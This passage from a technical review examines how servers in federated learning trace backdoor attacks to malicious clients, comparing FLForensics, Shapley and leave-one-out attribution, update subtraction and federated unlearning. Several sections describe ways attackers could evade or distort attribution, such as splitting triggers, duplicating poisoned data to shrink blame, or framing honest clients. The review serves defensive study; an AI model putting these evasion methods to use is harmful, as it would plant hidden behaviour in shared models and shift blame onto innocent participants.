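With more attackers or more uneven data, the method's errors were mostly missed attackers. On CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack, it made no errors when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious. It missed one of 30 attackers at 30% and two of 40 at 40%. When each group received 70% of its own class instead of 50%, it missed three of 20 attackers. It accused no honest client in any of these tests. Some of the missed attackers may have been label-rich, because an attacker with many real sneaker pictures would also get a high second score.

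### Comparisons with other methods

FLForensics did better overall than Poison Forensics, which groups training examples by their gradients. On CIFAR-10, Poison Forensics flagged 12.5% to 22.5% of honest clients as malicious, even though Jia and colleagues gave it access to the clients' training data. Poison Forensics did make one fewer error than FLForensics on tweets under the Scaling attack.

The comparison depends partly on how Poison Forensics, the older method, was adapted. It identifies suspicious examples, so a rule had to be added to identify suspicious clients. The rule marks a client as malicious if its share of flagged examples is above the overall share. A different rule might have wrongly marked fewer honest clients.

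FLDetector, the earlier method that looks for inconsistent updates during training, often did much worse. On CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack, it flagged 54% of honest clients and missed 85% of attackers. This was partly predictable because the attackers in that test followed the normal training procedure on doctored data, which FLDetector can't detect in principle. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, it flagged every honest client and no attackers on three datasets, so it separated the two groups perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round.

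FLForensics also starts with a misclassified input, which FLDetector lacks, so these results don't show that a server could replace its filters with forensics.

### When the attack is weak or absent

Jia and colleagues also tried to evade the method by varying how often the attackers attacked and what the trigger looked like. They conclude that whatever hides the attackers also weakens the backdoor. In the random-timing test described earlier, for example, more attackers escaped as they attacked less often, but the ASR also fell.

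Some attackers in that test escaped while the backdoor still worked on most triggered inputs, so the dilemma isn't absolute. The attackers in these tests also never tried to raise their second scores directly, which is the obvious way to look like a label-rich client. If the attackers' average second score in the invented example were 6 instead of 0.4, their ratio would be 1.5 and the threshold about 1.42. The server would then clear them and accuse the ten honest label-rich clients. It is an open question whether an attacker could do this while keeping the backdoor effective.

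Weak attacks can also lead to false accusations. In two tests where the trigger had almost no effect (an ASR of 0.1% or less), the method missed all 20 malicious clients and accused 12.5% of the honest ones. That is again ten clients, as one would expect if the label-rich group were the only cluster with a positive average score. A real investigation would rarely start from such a trigger, because hardly any triggered inputs received the target label. But the tests show what could happen if a server investigates an ordinary mistake as an attack.

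Results vary at somewhat higher attack success rates (ASR). When the malicious clients attacked in every tenth round, the ASR was 11.6%, and the method flagged all of them but also ten honest clients. When the trigger appeared in random positions, the ASR was 10.2%, and the method flagged no honest clients but missed 30% of the malicious ones.

Jia and colleagues propose a check for ordinary mistakes. If every cluster with a positive average first score has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the server concludes that the input doesn't carry a trigger and stops investigating. In the invented example without an attack, the server would stop because the label-rich cluster's ratio is 1.2. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 inputs from an attack and 49 of 50 other inputs.

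Those error rates could still be too high, because most mistakes probably have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose users report 10,000 errors, of which 100 come from a backdoor. At the measured rates, the check would pass 96 of these and 198 of the ordinary errors, so two out of three investigations would have no attacker to find. The check misjudged only one ordinary error in the test, so the true rate for ordinary errors could be several times higher or lower. Jia and colleagues don't report how the check performs on a model that no one has attacked.

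Other detection methods can have the same problem. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing each client's model on artificial data during training. One version, as described, flags a client as potentially malicious unless its loss is below the median. This would flag about half the clients even if all were honest.

### Evidence from later work

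No one appears to have tested FLForensics independently. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) cites it but doesn't apply it, because the method needs gradient information from training, which the code-completion systems in that paper don't keep. Dou and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote FLForensics, compare their detector with ten defences but not with FLForensics.

Such tests are worthwhile. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs attacks and defences under common conditions, found that several popular ones performed worse than their original papers reported.

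Later studies confirm that honest clients with unusual data risk being wrongly flagged. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training-time defences, including its own, on four non-IID image datasets with 20 clients. FLAME, which clusters updates and adds noise to the model, caught nearly every attacker but wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients under every attack. Snowball wrongly flagged almost 88% of honest clients.

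Abacha and colleagues' method flagged between 1.1% and 9.1%. Like FLForensics, it checks suspected clients a second time, but it uses their record over many rounds instead of another input, so honest clients that looked suspicious in one round can recover. A wrongly flagged client in this setting loses some or all of its influence on a round of training, which is less serious than being accused of sabotage. The comparison did not include FLForensics.

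*FedAttr* (2026) is a closer parallel because it also traces something in a finished model to individual clients. It looks for the signal that a watermark leaves when ten clients jointly fine-tune a language model. With IID or moderately uneven data, it identified all the responsible clients and flagged no others. As the data became more uneven, it first missed some responsible clients, finding only 67%, and then, in the most extreme test, wrongly flagged 11% of the others. FLForensics may have a similar limit, but Jia and colleagues didn't test data that uneven.

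### Framing an honest client

So far, false accusations have been accidents, but someone could also try to cause one. Rose and colleagues point out that a person who reports misclassified inputs could choose them to incriminate a particular data owner. They assume reporters are honest, and suggest adding existing safeguards based on cryptographic commitments, which fix a value so that nobody can change it later. Such safeguards could help establish that a report is genuine, but a real misclassification can still point to an innocent client.

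FLForensics is potentially vulnerable to deliberately crafted inputs that implicate honest clients, because it starts from the reported input and accuses at least one cluster whenever any has a positive average first score. The check for ordinary mistakes offers some protection, but Jia and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen inputs and left crafted ones to future work.

A client could also manipulate the scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one client could raise its own measured contribution and change the shares of honest clients without noticeably harming the model. Their attack aimed to gain credit, and they tested it on leave-one-out and Shapley scores, which measure contributions to accuracy. It is unclear whether a similar attack could shift blame under a gradient score.

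An attacker can frame an honest client more easily if clients can influence what others send. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) proposes that clients exchange parts of their updates for privacy, and considers an attacker who uses the exchange to discredit honest participants. An update that contains parts of other clients' updates is poor evidence against its sender. Even without such exchanges, the server needs reliable proof of who sent each stored update.

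Repeating the analysis on several misclassified inputs from different users would reduce the influence of a single dishonest reporter, and each additional input requires only one more gradient per checkpoint. This wouldn't protect the sneaker shop, though, because its updates push the model towards "sneaker" on nearly every input. Retraining without the accused clients is a more direct check on whether the backdoor depended on them.

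## What happens to the backdoor when a client is taken out?

A gradient score measures how far a client's updates pushed the model, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor depended on that client. To find out, the server can retrain the model without the client. The result depends on which other clients are still taking part. If several attackers planted the same backdoor, the others can keep it in place when one is removed, so removing clients one at a time can make every attacker look innocent. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit, is meant to avoid this by averaging a client's effect over many different groups of clients.

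### Two ways to assign responsibility

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ clients, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the clients in $S$ train the model. The outcome could be the ASR, but the simplest version is 1 if the backdoor is present and 0 if it isn't. The leave-one-out effect of client $i$ is then

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For the Shapley value, imagine that the clients join one at a time in a random order. Each client contributes the change in the outcome at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

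$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the clients in $S$ join before client $i$.

Suppose a federation has three malicious clients and two honest ones, and the backdoor appears only when malicious clients outnumber honest ones. This is the simplest form of Ozdayi and colleagues' conjecture, in which every client has equal influence. Removing a malicious client leaves two of each, so the backdoor disappears, while removing an honest client leaves three malicious clients and one honest one, so the backdoor remains. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 1 for each malicious client and 0 for each honest one.

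In the Shapley calculation, a malicious client brings about the backdoor only if equal numbers of malicious and honest clients joined before it. This is always true if it joins first or last. If it joins third, two of the other four clients are already there, and four of the six possible pairs contain one of each kind. If it joins second or fourth, the numbers can't be equal. All five positions are equally likely, so

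$$\phi_{\text{mal}} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1\right) = \tfrac{8}{15}$$

An honest client eliminates the backdoor if the malicious clients are ahead by exactly one when it joins. This can happen only in second or fourth position, with a probability of 3/4 in each, so

$$\phi_{\text{hon}} = -\tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = -\tfrac{3}{10}$$

The five Shapley values add up to 3 × 8/15 − 2 × 3/10 = 1, which is the whole backdoor. The leave-one-out effects add up to 3, so they can't be shares of the backdoor. The honest clients' negative Shapley values show that they suppress the backdoor, although removing one of them makes no difference.

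If instead any two of the three malicious clients are enough to cause the backdoor, however many honest clients take part, removing one leaves two and the backdoor survives. Every client's leave-one-out effect is then 0, as if nobody had caused the backdoor. In the Shapley calculation, the second malicious client to join always brings about the backdoor. Each of the three has a one in three chance of being second, so each gets 1/3.

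The table adds a rule under which the backdoor needs all three malicious clients.

| The backdoor appears when | Leave-one-out: malicious | Leave-one-out: honest | Shapley: malicious | Shapley: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients outnumber honest ones | 1 | 0 | 8/15 | −3/10 |
| At least two malicious clients take part | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three malicious clients take part | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

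The last two rows have identical Shapley values, but the number of clients the server must remove differs. If the backdoor needs all three attackers, removing any one of them stops it. If two attackers are enough to keep the backdoor working, the server has to remove at least two. The Shapley value divides the responsibility sensibly in both cases but doesn't show this difference.

The Shapley value also depends on federations that never existed. Under the outnumbering rule, three eighths of each attacker's value comes from orders in which it joins first and trains a model alone. An accused client could reasonably object that these orders have little to do with what happened.

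### Distributed backdoors

Attackers can also divide the trigger among themselves. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a nine-pixel trigger in the upper left corner of a picture, split into three parts of three pixels. Each malicious client trained on pictures with one part, but the attackers used the complete trigger on the finished model. The ASR was 98.4% on handwritten digits and 99.8% on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as when every attacker trained with the whole trigger.

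No single client taught the model the complete trigger, so the question of which client planted it may have no good answer. The last row of the table shows the case where the backdoor works only if the model has learned all three parts, each supplied by a different client. The row above shows the case where two parts are enough. A real network is probably in between, with the ASR falling by some amount for each missing part.

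The division of blame also changes if several clients plant the same part. Suppose the backdoor needs parts A, B and C, and two clients plant A, one plants B and one plants C. Removing either A client leaves the backdoor intact, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, while the B and C clients each have an effect of 1. In the Shapley calculation, an A client completes the backdoor only if it joins after the B and C clients and before the other A client. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each A client gets 1/12 of the blame. The B and C clients get 5/12 each.

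If only one client planted A, its share would be 1/3. Adding a second client with the same data reduces the two clients' combined share to 1/6. An attacker can therefore lower a client's Shapley value by duplicating its poison, although the value doesn't drop to zero as the leave-one-out effect does.

A gradient score could still be positive for every attacker here, because it measures how a client's update moves the model's output, not whether the backdoor needs that client. Each attacker's part of the trigger should push the model's answer on the complete trigger towards the target label. However, Jia and colleagues didn't include distributed triggers in their main experiments.

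### The cost of exact answers

Measuring leave-one-out effects for 100 clients requires 100 further training runs. Computing exact Shapley values requires one run for every possible group of clients, which means 32 runs for five clients and more than a million for 20.

Sampling the orders makes this cheaper. Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, use Chebyshev's inequality to find how many orders are enough. If the estimate should be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it takes

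$$m \ge \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

random orders, where $f_i$ is client $i$'s contribution in one order. When any two of three attackers are enough, an attacker contributes 1 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 2/9. Getting within 0.1 with 95% probability takes 445 orders. With 100 clients, each order contains up to 100 groups, so this could still mean more than 40,000 training runs.

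Otmani and colleagues need fewer orders because they pair each one with its reverse. A client that joins early in one joins late in the other, so its two contributions should tend to balance out. This fails for the attackers in the example. The second of the three malicious clients to join is also the second of the three to join in the reversed order, so the reversed order adds no information about that client.

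### Estimating removal without retraining

Fed-Influence avoids retraining by estimating how the model would have changed without a client. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, define a client's influence as the weights of the model trained without it minus the weights of the actual model. They write this difference after round $t$ as $\epsilon_t$ and estimate it with

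$$\epsilon_t \approx M_t\,\epsilon_{t-1} + d_t$$

The term $d_t$ is the direct effect, the change from leaving the client's model out of that round's average. The server can calculate it exactly from the models it received. The term $M_t\,\epsilon_{t-1}$ covers the indirect effect, which arises because the other clients would have started the round from a different global model and ended with different local weights if the client had been absent.

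The matrix $M_t$ describes how a difference in the starting weights changes during local training. For a model with one weight and a local learning rate $\beta$, each training step multiplies the difference by $1 - \beta H$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. With several weights, $H$ becomes a matrix, and $M_t$ averages the combined effect of these steps over the remaining clients.

In the earlier toy model, suppose an attacker takes part only in round 1 and raises the trigger's weight $v$ by 5. In each later round, the honest clients take one local step with $\beta = 0.1$ and $H = 1$, which multiplies $v$ by 0.9. Ten rounds later, $v$ is 1.74. Without the attacker it would have been 0, so the true effect of removal is −1.74. Fed-Influence starts with a direct effect of −5 and multiplies it by 0.9 ten times, which also gives −1.74.

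The estimate is exact here only because the curvature is constant. In general, the method assumes that the loss has a second derivative, that its curvature stays within fixed limits, and that removing a client changes the weights by a limited amount. The derivation also assumes that training uses FedAvg and that each client uses all its data at every training step.

Even under these assumptions, errors can build up. With a small learning rate and a strictly bowl-shaped loss, each round shrinks the errors from earlier rounds, and the bound on the total error doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the loss is convex but flat in some directions, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A neural network's loss curves downwards in some directions, and there the bound grows exponentially. With $H = -1$ in the example, each round would multiply the difference by 1.1, so an early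 error would grow almost 14,000-fold over the next 100 rounds. In a small test network, the length of the estimate reached about $10^{11}$ by round 200.

Xue and colleagues limit the problem by checking each layer separately. Once the indirect effect in a layer starts to grow, they drop it for the rest of training and keep only the direct effect of the current round. This prevents the explosion, but it could be a serious weakness for attributing backdoors, because a layer without the indirect effect has an estimate of zero whenever the client isn't taking part. In the example, the attacker's estimated effect after round 11 would be 0 instead of −1.74.

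Calculating the curvature exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so the server approximates it from gradients that clients send for randomly chosen examples. In the image experiments by Xue and colleagues, each client took two local steps per round and sent 50 gradients per step, so it uploaded 100 gradients per round, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. They nonetheless call the extra communication slight. Gradients of single examples may also reveal more about the data than an ordinary update does, and a malicious client could send false ones.

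To measure the accuracy of the method, they retrained without individual clients and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate:

| Model | Clients | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | Synthetic, non-IID | 0.99 |
| Image network without activation functions | 50 | Handwritten characters, IID | 0.80 |
| Ordinary image network | 100 | Handwritten characters, non-IID | 0.62 |

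The last row is closest to the backdoored models in the experiments described so far. A correlation of 0.62 means the estimates account for about 38% of the variation in the true effects. This may be enough to find the most harmful clients, but it is weak evidence against any particular client.

These comparisons used the loss on ordinary test data, and the main experiments involved no attack or triggered inputs. In a further test, Xue and colleagues removed the clients with the worst estimated influence partway through training and continued without them. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.7% with logistic regression and from 76.1% to 76.5% with the ordinary image network. This method might well miss a backdoor attacker, because a backdoor usually does little harm to accuracy.

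To apply the method to a backdoor, the server could in principle add the estimated change to the global model's weights and measure the loss on a trojaned sandal. But even a perfect estimate would have the limitations of the leave-one-out effect. If any two of three attackers were enough to implant the backdoor, the estimated model without one of them would still classify the sandal as a sneaker.

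### Shapley values from a single training run

Federated versions of the Shapley value also avoid retraining. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, for example, calculates the value separately for each round:

$$\phi_i^t = \sum_{S \subseteq S_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|S_t|-|S|-1)!}{|S_t|!}\,\big[v(w_{t,S \cup \{i\}}) - v(w_{t,S})\big]$$

In the technical report (2022), $w_{t,S}$ is the model for the group $S$, built only from that group's contributions to round $t$. A client's total is the sum over the rounds. With ten clients in a round, the server has to build and test 1,024 models, but no retraining is needed.

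*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) describes GTG-Shapley, an approximation that takes less computation. It skips rounds in which the global model barely improves, samples some of the orders in the remaining rounds, and ignores contributions below a minimum size.

These shortcuts could hide a backdoor if the server measures improvement by accuracy, because an attacker that waits until the model has nearly converged acts in the rounds that the method skips. The server would have to calculate the attack success rate (ASR) instead of accuracy, and this requires triggered inputs.

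Once the global model has the backdoor, every group in the next round inherits it. Leaving the malicious clients out of one average may then barely change the ASR, so every client's value for that round is close to zero. The total then credits the clients that planted the backdoor but gives little credit to those that maintained it. Retraining without those clients might give a very different result.

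To Pejo's knowledge, every earlier study in this field uses accuracy or loss as the outcome. He instead calculated separate scores for accuracy, fairness, tolerance to random noise and resistance to adversarial examples, in federations of four and 20 clients. These scores were largely unrelated. He didn't test backdoors, but the result suggests that a client's contribution to accuracy may be a poor substitute for its contribution to the ASR.

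Some recent defences do this. Otmani and colleagues estimate each client's Shapley value from accuracy on a test set, sort the clients into one or two clusters by their values, and leave the lower cluster out of the average. In their experiments on handwritten digits, each of the 20 clients held only three of the ten digits, and between four and ten were malicious. The method kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model even when half the clients were malicious.

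However, the detailed results are for an attack in which clients reverse the signs of their weights, which damages accuracy directly. Otmani and colleagues say a backdoor attack gave similar results, but they don't report its ASR. A Shapley value based on accuracy seems unlikely to expose a client that leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

*Secure-CHG* (2026) reduces the computation further by replacing accuracy after retraining with a quadratic function of the clients' updates, for which a formula gives the Shapley values directly. The function also accounts for "hardness", on the assumption that malicious examples remain difficult for the model to learn. This may help to detect attackers, but the Shapley values divide up the quadratic function rather than the backdoor's success. None of these recent methods calculates each client's Shapley share of the ASR.

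### Retraining without the suspects

If only one attacker is removed, the others can keep the backdoor in place. Removing all the suspects together avoids this problem. Jia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 under the Edge attack by retraining the model without the clients that FLForensics had flagged from their influence scores. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%.

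In this case, FLForensics had flagged 18 of the 20 malicious clients and no honest ones, so two attackers stayed in the retrained federation. The remaining 5.6% could come from those two attackers, or from ordinary mistakes on the unusual pictures this attack uses.

The result supports the accusations, because the backdoor's ASR fell by about two thirds without these clients. The evidence would be stronger with a run that removes 18 honest clients, to measure how much the ASR changes when the server trains with fewer participants, and another that removes all 20 attackers, to measure how far the ASR could fall. Repeating the runs would also help, because part of the change could be chance.

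A drop in the ASR also can't show that every accused client is guilty. With only one influence score, the method would have accused all 20 attackers and nine honest clients in this experiment. Retraining without all 29 would probably have weakened the backdoor at least as much.

The server could add the suspects back one at a time and clear those whose return doesn't restore the backdoor. This can also fail if any two of three attackers are enough to plant the backdoor, because adding only one of them to a group of honest clients has no effect, and the server would clear all three. It would have to add suspects back in pairs, which takes 406 training runs for 29 suspects.

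Even one full retraining takes a lot of work. Jia and colleagues cite FedRecover, an existing method that rebuilds a model after an attack with much less work for the clients.

### Subtracting the suspects' updates

Zeng and colleagues used a much cheaper form of removal. They picked out clients that appeared repeatedly in suspicious rounds, then subtracted their updates from the finished model:

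$$\hat{w} = w_T - \sum_{t \in T_a} \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{k \in A_t} \Delta_t^k$$

Here $w_T$ is the finished model, $T_a$ is the set of suspicious rounds, and $A_t$ is the set of suspects who took part in round $t$. The server can do this in seconds if it has kept the updates. The method then multiplies the result by a constant to make up for the missing updates.

| Data and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
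|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, whole trigger | 97.57% | 5.57% | 98.51% | 96.90% |
| Digits, distributed trigger | 98.42% | 17.98% | 98.92% | 95.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole trigger | 99.50% | 8.03% | 87.49% | 82.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed trigger | 99.80% | 18.89% | 85.30% | 79.85% |

The attack success rate fell far more than accuracy in all four cases. This is good evidence that the suspects' updates contained much of the backdoor, and that subtracting them didn't just damage the model in general. Subtracting the same number of honest clients' updates would have made a useful comparison.

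More of the backdoor remained with the distributed trigger. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to having to find the clients behind every part of the trigger. But if the backdoor had needed all three parts, finding the clients behind one of them should have been enough to stop it. The remaining ASR of 18% to 19% suggests that some parts still worked without the others on some pictures. The list of suspects was imperfect, though, so part of the difference could also come from attackers that the method missed.

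### Why subtraction differs from retraining

The subtraction removes an attacker's direct contribution but leaves every later honest update unchanged. Honest clients computed those updates starting from poisoned weights, and would have sent different ones without the attack.

Subtracting an attacker's update can give a different result from retraining without the attacker. In the Fed-Influence example with a single attack, the attacker raised $v$ by 5, and ten rounds of honest training then reduced it to 1.74, so the honest updates add up to −3.26. Subtracting the attacker's 5 leaves $v$ at −3.26, whereas retraining without the attacker would leave it at 0. The difference arises because subtraction removes the attacker's update but keeps the honest clients' corrections to it.

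This error makes the repaired model look better than it should on a trojaned sandal. A negative $v$ pushes the answer further towards "sandal", so subtraction can reduce the ASR more than true removal would. The same error on other weights can damage accuracy. If an attacker's update disturbed a weight that matters for ordinary pictures, honest clients would have compensated for it, and their changes would remain after the subtraction. This may explain some of the accuracy the repaired models lost.

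Honest training can also build new features on top of poisoned ones. Part of the backdoor may then end up in the honest clients' updates, and subtracting the attacker's updates wouldn't remove that part.

Subtraction is equivalent to setting $M_t$ to the identity matrix in Fed-Influence, as if honest training preserved any difference in the starting weights. So it counts the full −5 for the attack in round 1, although only −1.74 of the effect was left by round 11.

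Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between their repaired model and a "healthy" one trained by honest clients. But in the proof, they build the healthy model from the server's stored honest updates, which came from clients that started with poisoned weights. In the example, this healthy model would also have a $v$ of −3.26. The theorem therefore compares the repaired model with a model made by averaging the same updates differently, and doesn't limit its distance from a retrained model. They also leave the rounds without attacks out of the proof, although multiplying the whole model by a constant changes what those rounds contribute too.

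### What federated unlearning adds

Federated unlearning removes a client's contribution from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The main motive is privacy law, such as the right to erasure in the EU's data protection regulation. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into those that use stored updates to speed up retraining and those that work without a stored history. The second kind would suit a server that had kept no checkpoints.

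FedCARE itself needs no stored updates. The client that is leaving trains the model in reverse, changing the weights to raise the loss on its own data. On its own, this could also destroy knowledge that the other clients need. The server therefore builds a generator that produces artificial pictures of each class from the trained model, and the client uses them to limit the damage. If $g_{\text{tar}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the client's data and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on the artificial pictures, the client moves the weights in the direction

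$$d = g_{\text{tar}} - \frac{\max(0,\; g_{\text{tar}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}})}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{tar}}$ is (3, 2) and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is (0, 1), then $d$ is (3, 0). The client still raises the loss on its own data but drops the part of the movement that would also raise it on the artificial pictures.

The remaining clients then train for a few rounds to restore accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that this can bring back what the model was supposed to forget. To prevent this, they let the clients retrain only the final part of the network, and the server removes any movement back towards the network's old weights. Subtraction has no such recovery stage, but adding one could reduce the accuracy loss in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

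The procedure relies on the accused client to run the forgetting step honestly on its poisoned data, but a malicious client could refuse or use only its clean pictures. The artificial pictures come from the backdoored model, so they could also contain traces of the trigger, and preserving the model's answers on them might preserve the backdoor.

Unlearning research often uses backdoors as a test because the ASR indicates whether the model has forgotten something. These tests usually involve only one attacker, which is the easy case. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), a single client adds a small white square to handwritten digits and labels them all "9". *$f$-FUM* (2026) corrupts most of one client's data, then removes that client from a group of five or ten. With one attacker, the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value both identify that client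 as the cause, so these tests don't show what happens when several clients share responsibility.

With several attackers, a low ASR after unlearning could even mean that the method failed. Suppose any two of three attackers are enough to implant the backdoor, and the server has to unlearn one of them. Retraining without that client would leave the backdoor intact, so a faithful unlearning method should too. Training in reverse on the client's triggered pictures would probably weaken the backdoor for all three, because they share a trigger. An investigator who treated this as a removal test would then blame one client for a backdoor that would have existed without it. Before using unlearning for attribution, one would have to show that it reproduces the results of retraining.

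*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) raises the related objection that removing a backdoor doesn't show that a method works in general, because the test ignores the overlap between the removed data and the remaining data. Honest clients have many ordinary sandal images like the departing client's, but none that teach the model to call a trojaned sandal a sneaker.

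Removal can also make a backdoor stronger. *BadFU* (2025) reports cases in which deleting data that had been suppressing a backdoor raised the ASR, and full retraining raised it more than approximate unlearning did. Under the outnumbering rule, two malicious clients and two honest ones produce no backdoor, but one appears if the server wrongly removes an honest client.

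## Can clients be traced from the model's outputs and neurons?

Zeng and colleagues subtracted suspects' updates from the finished model. The method that identified these suspects tracks how the global model's output for one triggered input changed during training, and checks which clients took part when it changed. It doesn't examine the updates clients sent. Other methods compare how neurons in the clients' models respond to an input. One of these is closely related to the gradient score.

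### Finding the rounds in which the answer changed

Suppose a user reports a trojaned picture of a sandal that the finished model labels "sneaker". The server runs the picture through the global model from every round and compares each output with the finished model's output. Zeng and colleagues measure similarity using the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, the ordinary distance between them, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

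A high similarity shows only that the model already had the backdoor. Because of backdoor inheritance, the similarity can stay high in later rounds even if no attacker takes part. The method therefore looks for abrupt changes from one round to the next. It applies three standard anomaly detectors to these changes and flags attack rounds by majority vote.

In an invented example, the probability of "sneaker" over seven rounds is 0.02, 0.03, 0.55, 0.50, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.97, with attacks in rounds 3, 5 and 7. The first two attacks raise the probability by 0.52 and 0.40. The third raises it by only 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation such as the 0.05 drop in round 4, when nobody attacked.

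Zeng and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacks began in round 40, with three rounds between one attack and the next. The late start probably helped the method, because the model had nearly converged by then. Earlier in training, honest updates can also change the model's answers abruptly.

The table shows results for attackers who all used the whole trigger. Precision is the share of flagged rounds that were attack rounds, and recall is the share of attack rounds that the method flagged.

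| Attack rounds | Digits: precision | Digits: recall | Fashion-MNIST: precision | Fashion-MNIST: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7% | 58.3% | 86.1% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 60.7% | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| 7 | 86.9% | 50.5% | 87.2% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 48.1% | 86.0% | 36.4% |
| 12 | 86.5% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 35.3% |

Recall falls as the attackers repeat the attack. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model already has the backdoor by then, so further attacks barely change its output. The method still finds more attack rounds in total, going from about two out of three to about six out of 12 on digits and four out of 12 on Fashion-MNIST.

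Results for distributed triggers fit this explanation. When a trigger is distributed, the model learns only part of it from each attack, so it should take longer to learn the whole trigger. Precision was lower, at 64% to 86%, but recall was higher than for whole triggers in seven of the ten comparisons.

Combining several similarity measures and detectors improved precision. With five attacks on digits, the full method reached 84.5%, compared with 51% to 66% with only one similarity measure and 52% to 59% with only one detector. However, some reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are higher than the average precision and recall allow. The averages may cover different sets of runs, so small differences between them mean little.

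### From attack rounds to attackers

The server then counts how often each client took part in the flagged rounds. Zeng and colleagues assume that at least half of the attackers join each attack round, so an attacker has a probability of 0.5 of taking part. An honest client's probability is below 0.1, because the server picks at most 10% of the clients. They conclude that two appearances make a client 25 times as likely to be an attacker as to be honest, since $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$.

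This confuses two probabilities. The figure of 25 is a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely two appearances are for an attacker and for an honest client. To find the probability that the client is an attacker, one also has to consider how rare attackers are. With three attackers among 100 clients, the odds before looking at any rounds are 3 to 97. Multiplying by 25 gives

$$\frac{3}{97} \times 25 = \frac{75}{97}$$

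which is a probability of 75/172, or about 44%. A client with two appearances is therefore still more likely to be honest than malicious.

The calculation also ignores the rounds that the client missed. If the server has flagged five rounds and a client took part in exactly two, its three absences are evidence that it is honest, because an honest client is more likely than a malicious one to miss an attack round. Each absence multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.9. The table includes this correction, assuming that all five rounds really were attack rounds.

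| Appearances in five attack rounds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 12% |
| 3 | 39 | 54% |
| 4 | 347 | 91% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 99% |

Zeng and colleagues state a stricter rule than the one in their argument, accusing only clients that appear more than twice. Under the same assumptions, this rule would catch half of the attackers on average, and about 36% of the accused clients would be honest.

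The measured results are of a similar order. The attackers struck five times in each of these tests:

| Data and trigger | 3 attackers: precision | 3 attackers: recall | 10 attackers: precision | 10 attackers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, whole | 69% | 83% | 53% | 48% |
| Digits, distributed | 62% | 73% | 54% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whole | 63% | 63% | 79% | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed | 62% | 63% | 46% | 41% |

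With ten attackers, the method found about half of them. Between a fifth and just over half of its accusations were false.

The simulation also made the attackers easier to find. In one set of runs, all three attackers took part in rounds 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56. A random draw of ten clients from 100 would include all three in fewer than one round in a thousand, so the experimenters must have scheduled them together. Attackers who can't choose their rounds would take part in the same round much less often. If there were ten attackers and only one joined each attack round, each attacker would appear in 10% of those rounds, as often as an honest client.

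Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when attackers appear no more often than honest clients. But they argue that spreading the attack across more clients makes it less effective. When 15 attackers each attacked once, the backdoor was weaker and faded more easily than when the same three attackers kept returning.

The server also can't use attendance to trace the attack if every client takes part in every round, as hospitals or banks might. It could still identify the attack rounds, but every client would have been present in all of them.

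### How much inheritance misleads a test of clients' models

A server could instead test each client's contribution directly, but honest clients can also test positive because they start from a global model that already carries the signal. *FedAttr* measured this effect in watermark experiments where three of the ten clients trained on watermarked text. After five rounds, a detector applied separately to each client's contribution flagged 57% to 71% of the honest clients. In one of the four settings, it flagged honest clients slightly more often than the responsible ones, so its flags were no use for telling them apart.

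The remedy is to subtract the score of the global model that the client received:

$$\text{score}(w_t + \Delta_t^k) - \text{score}(w_t)$$

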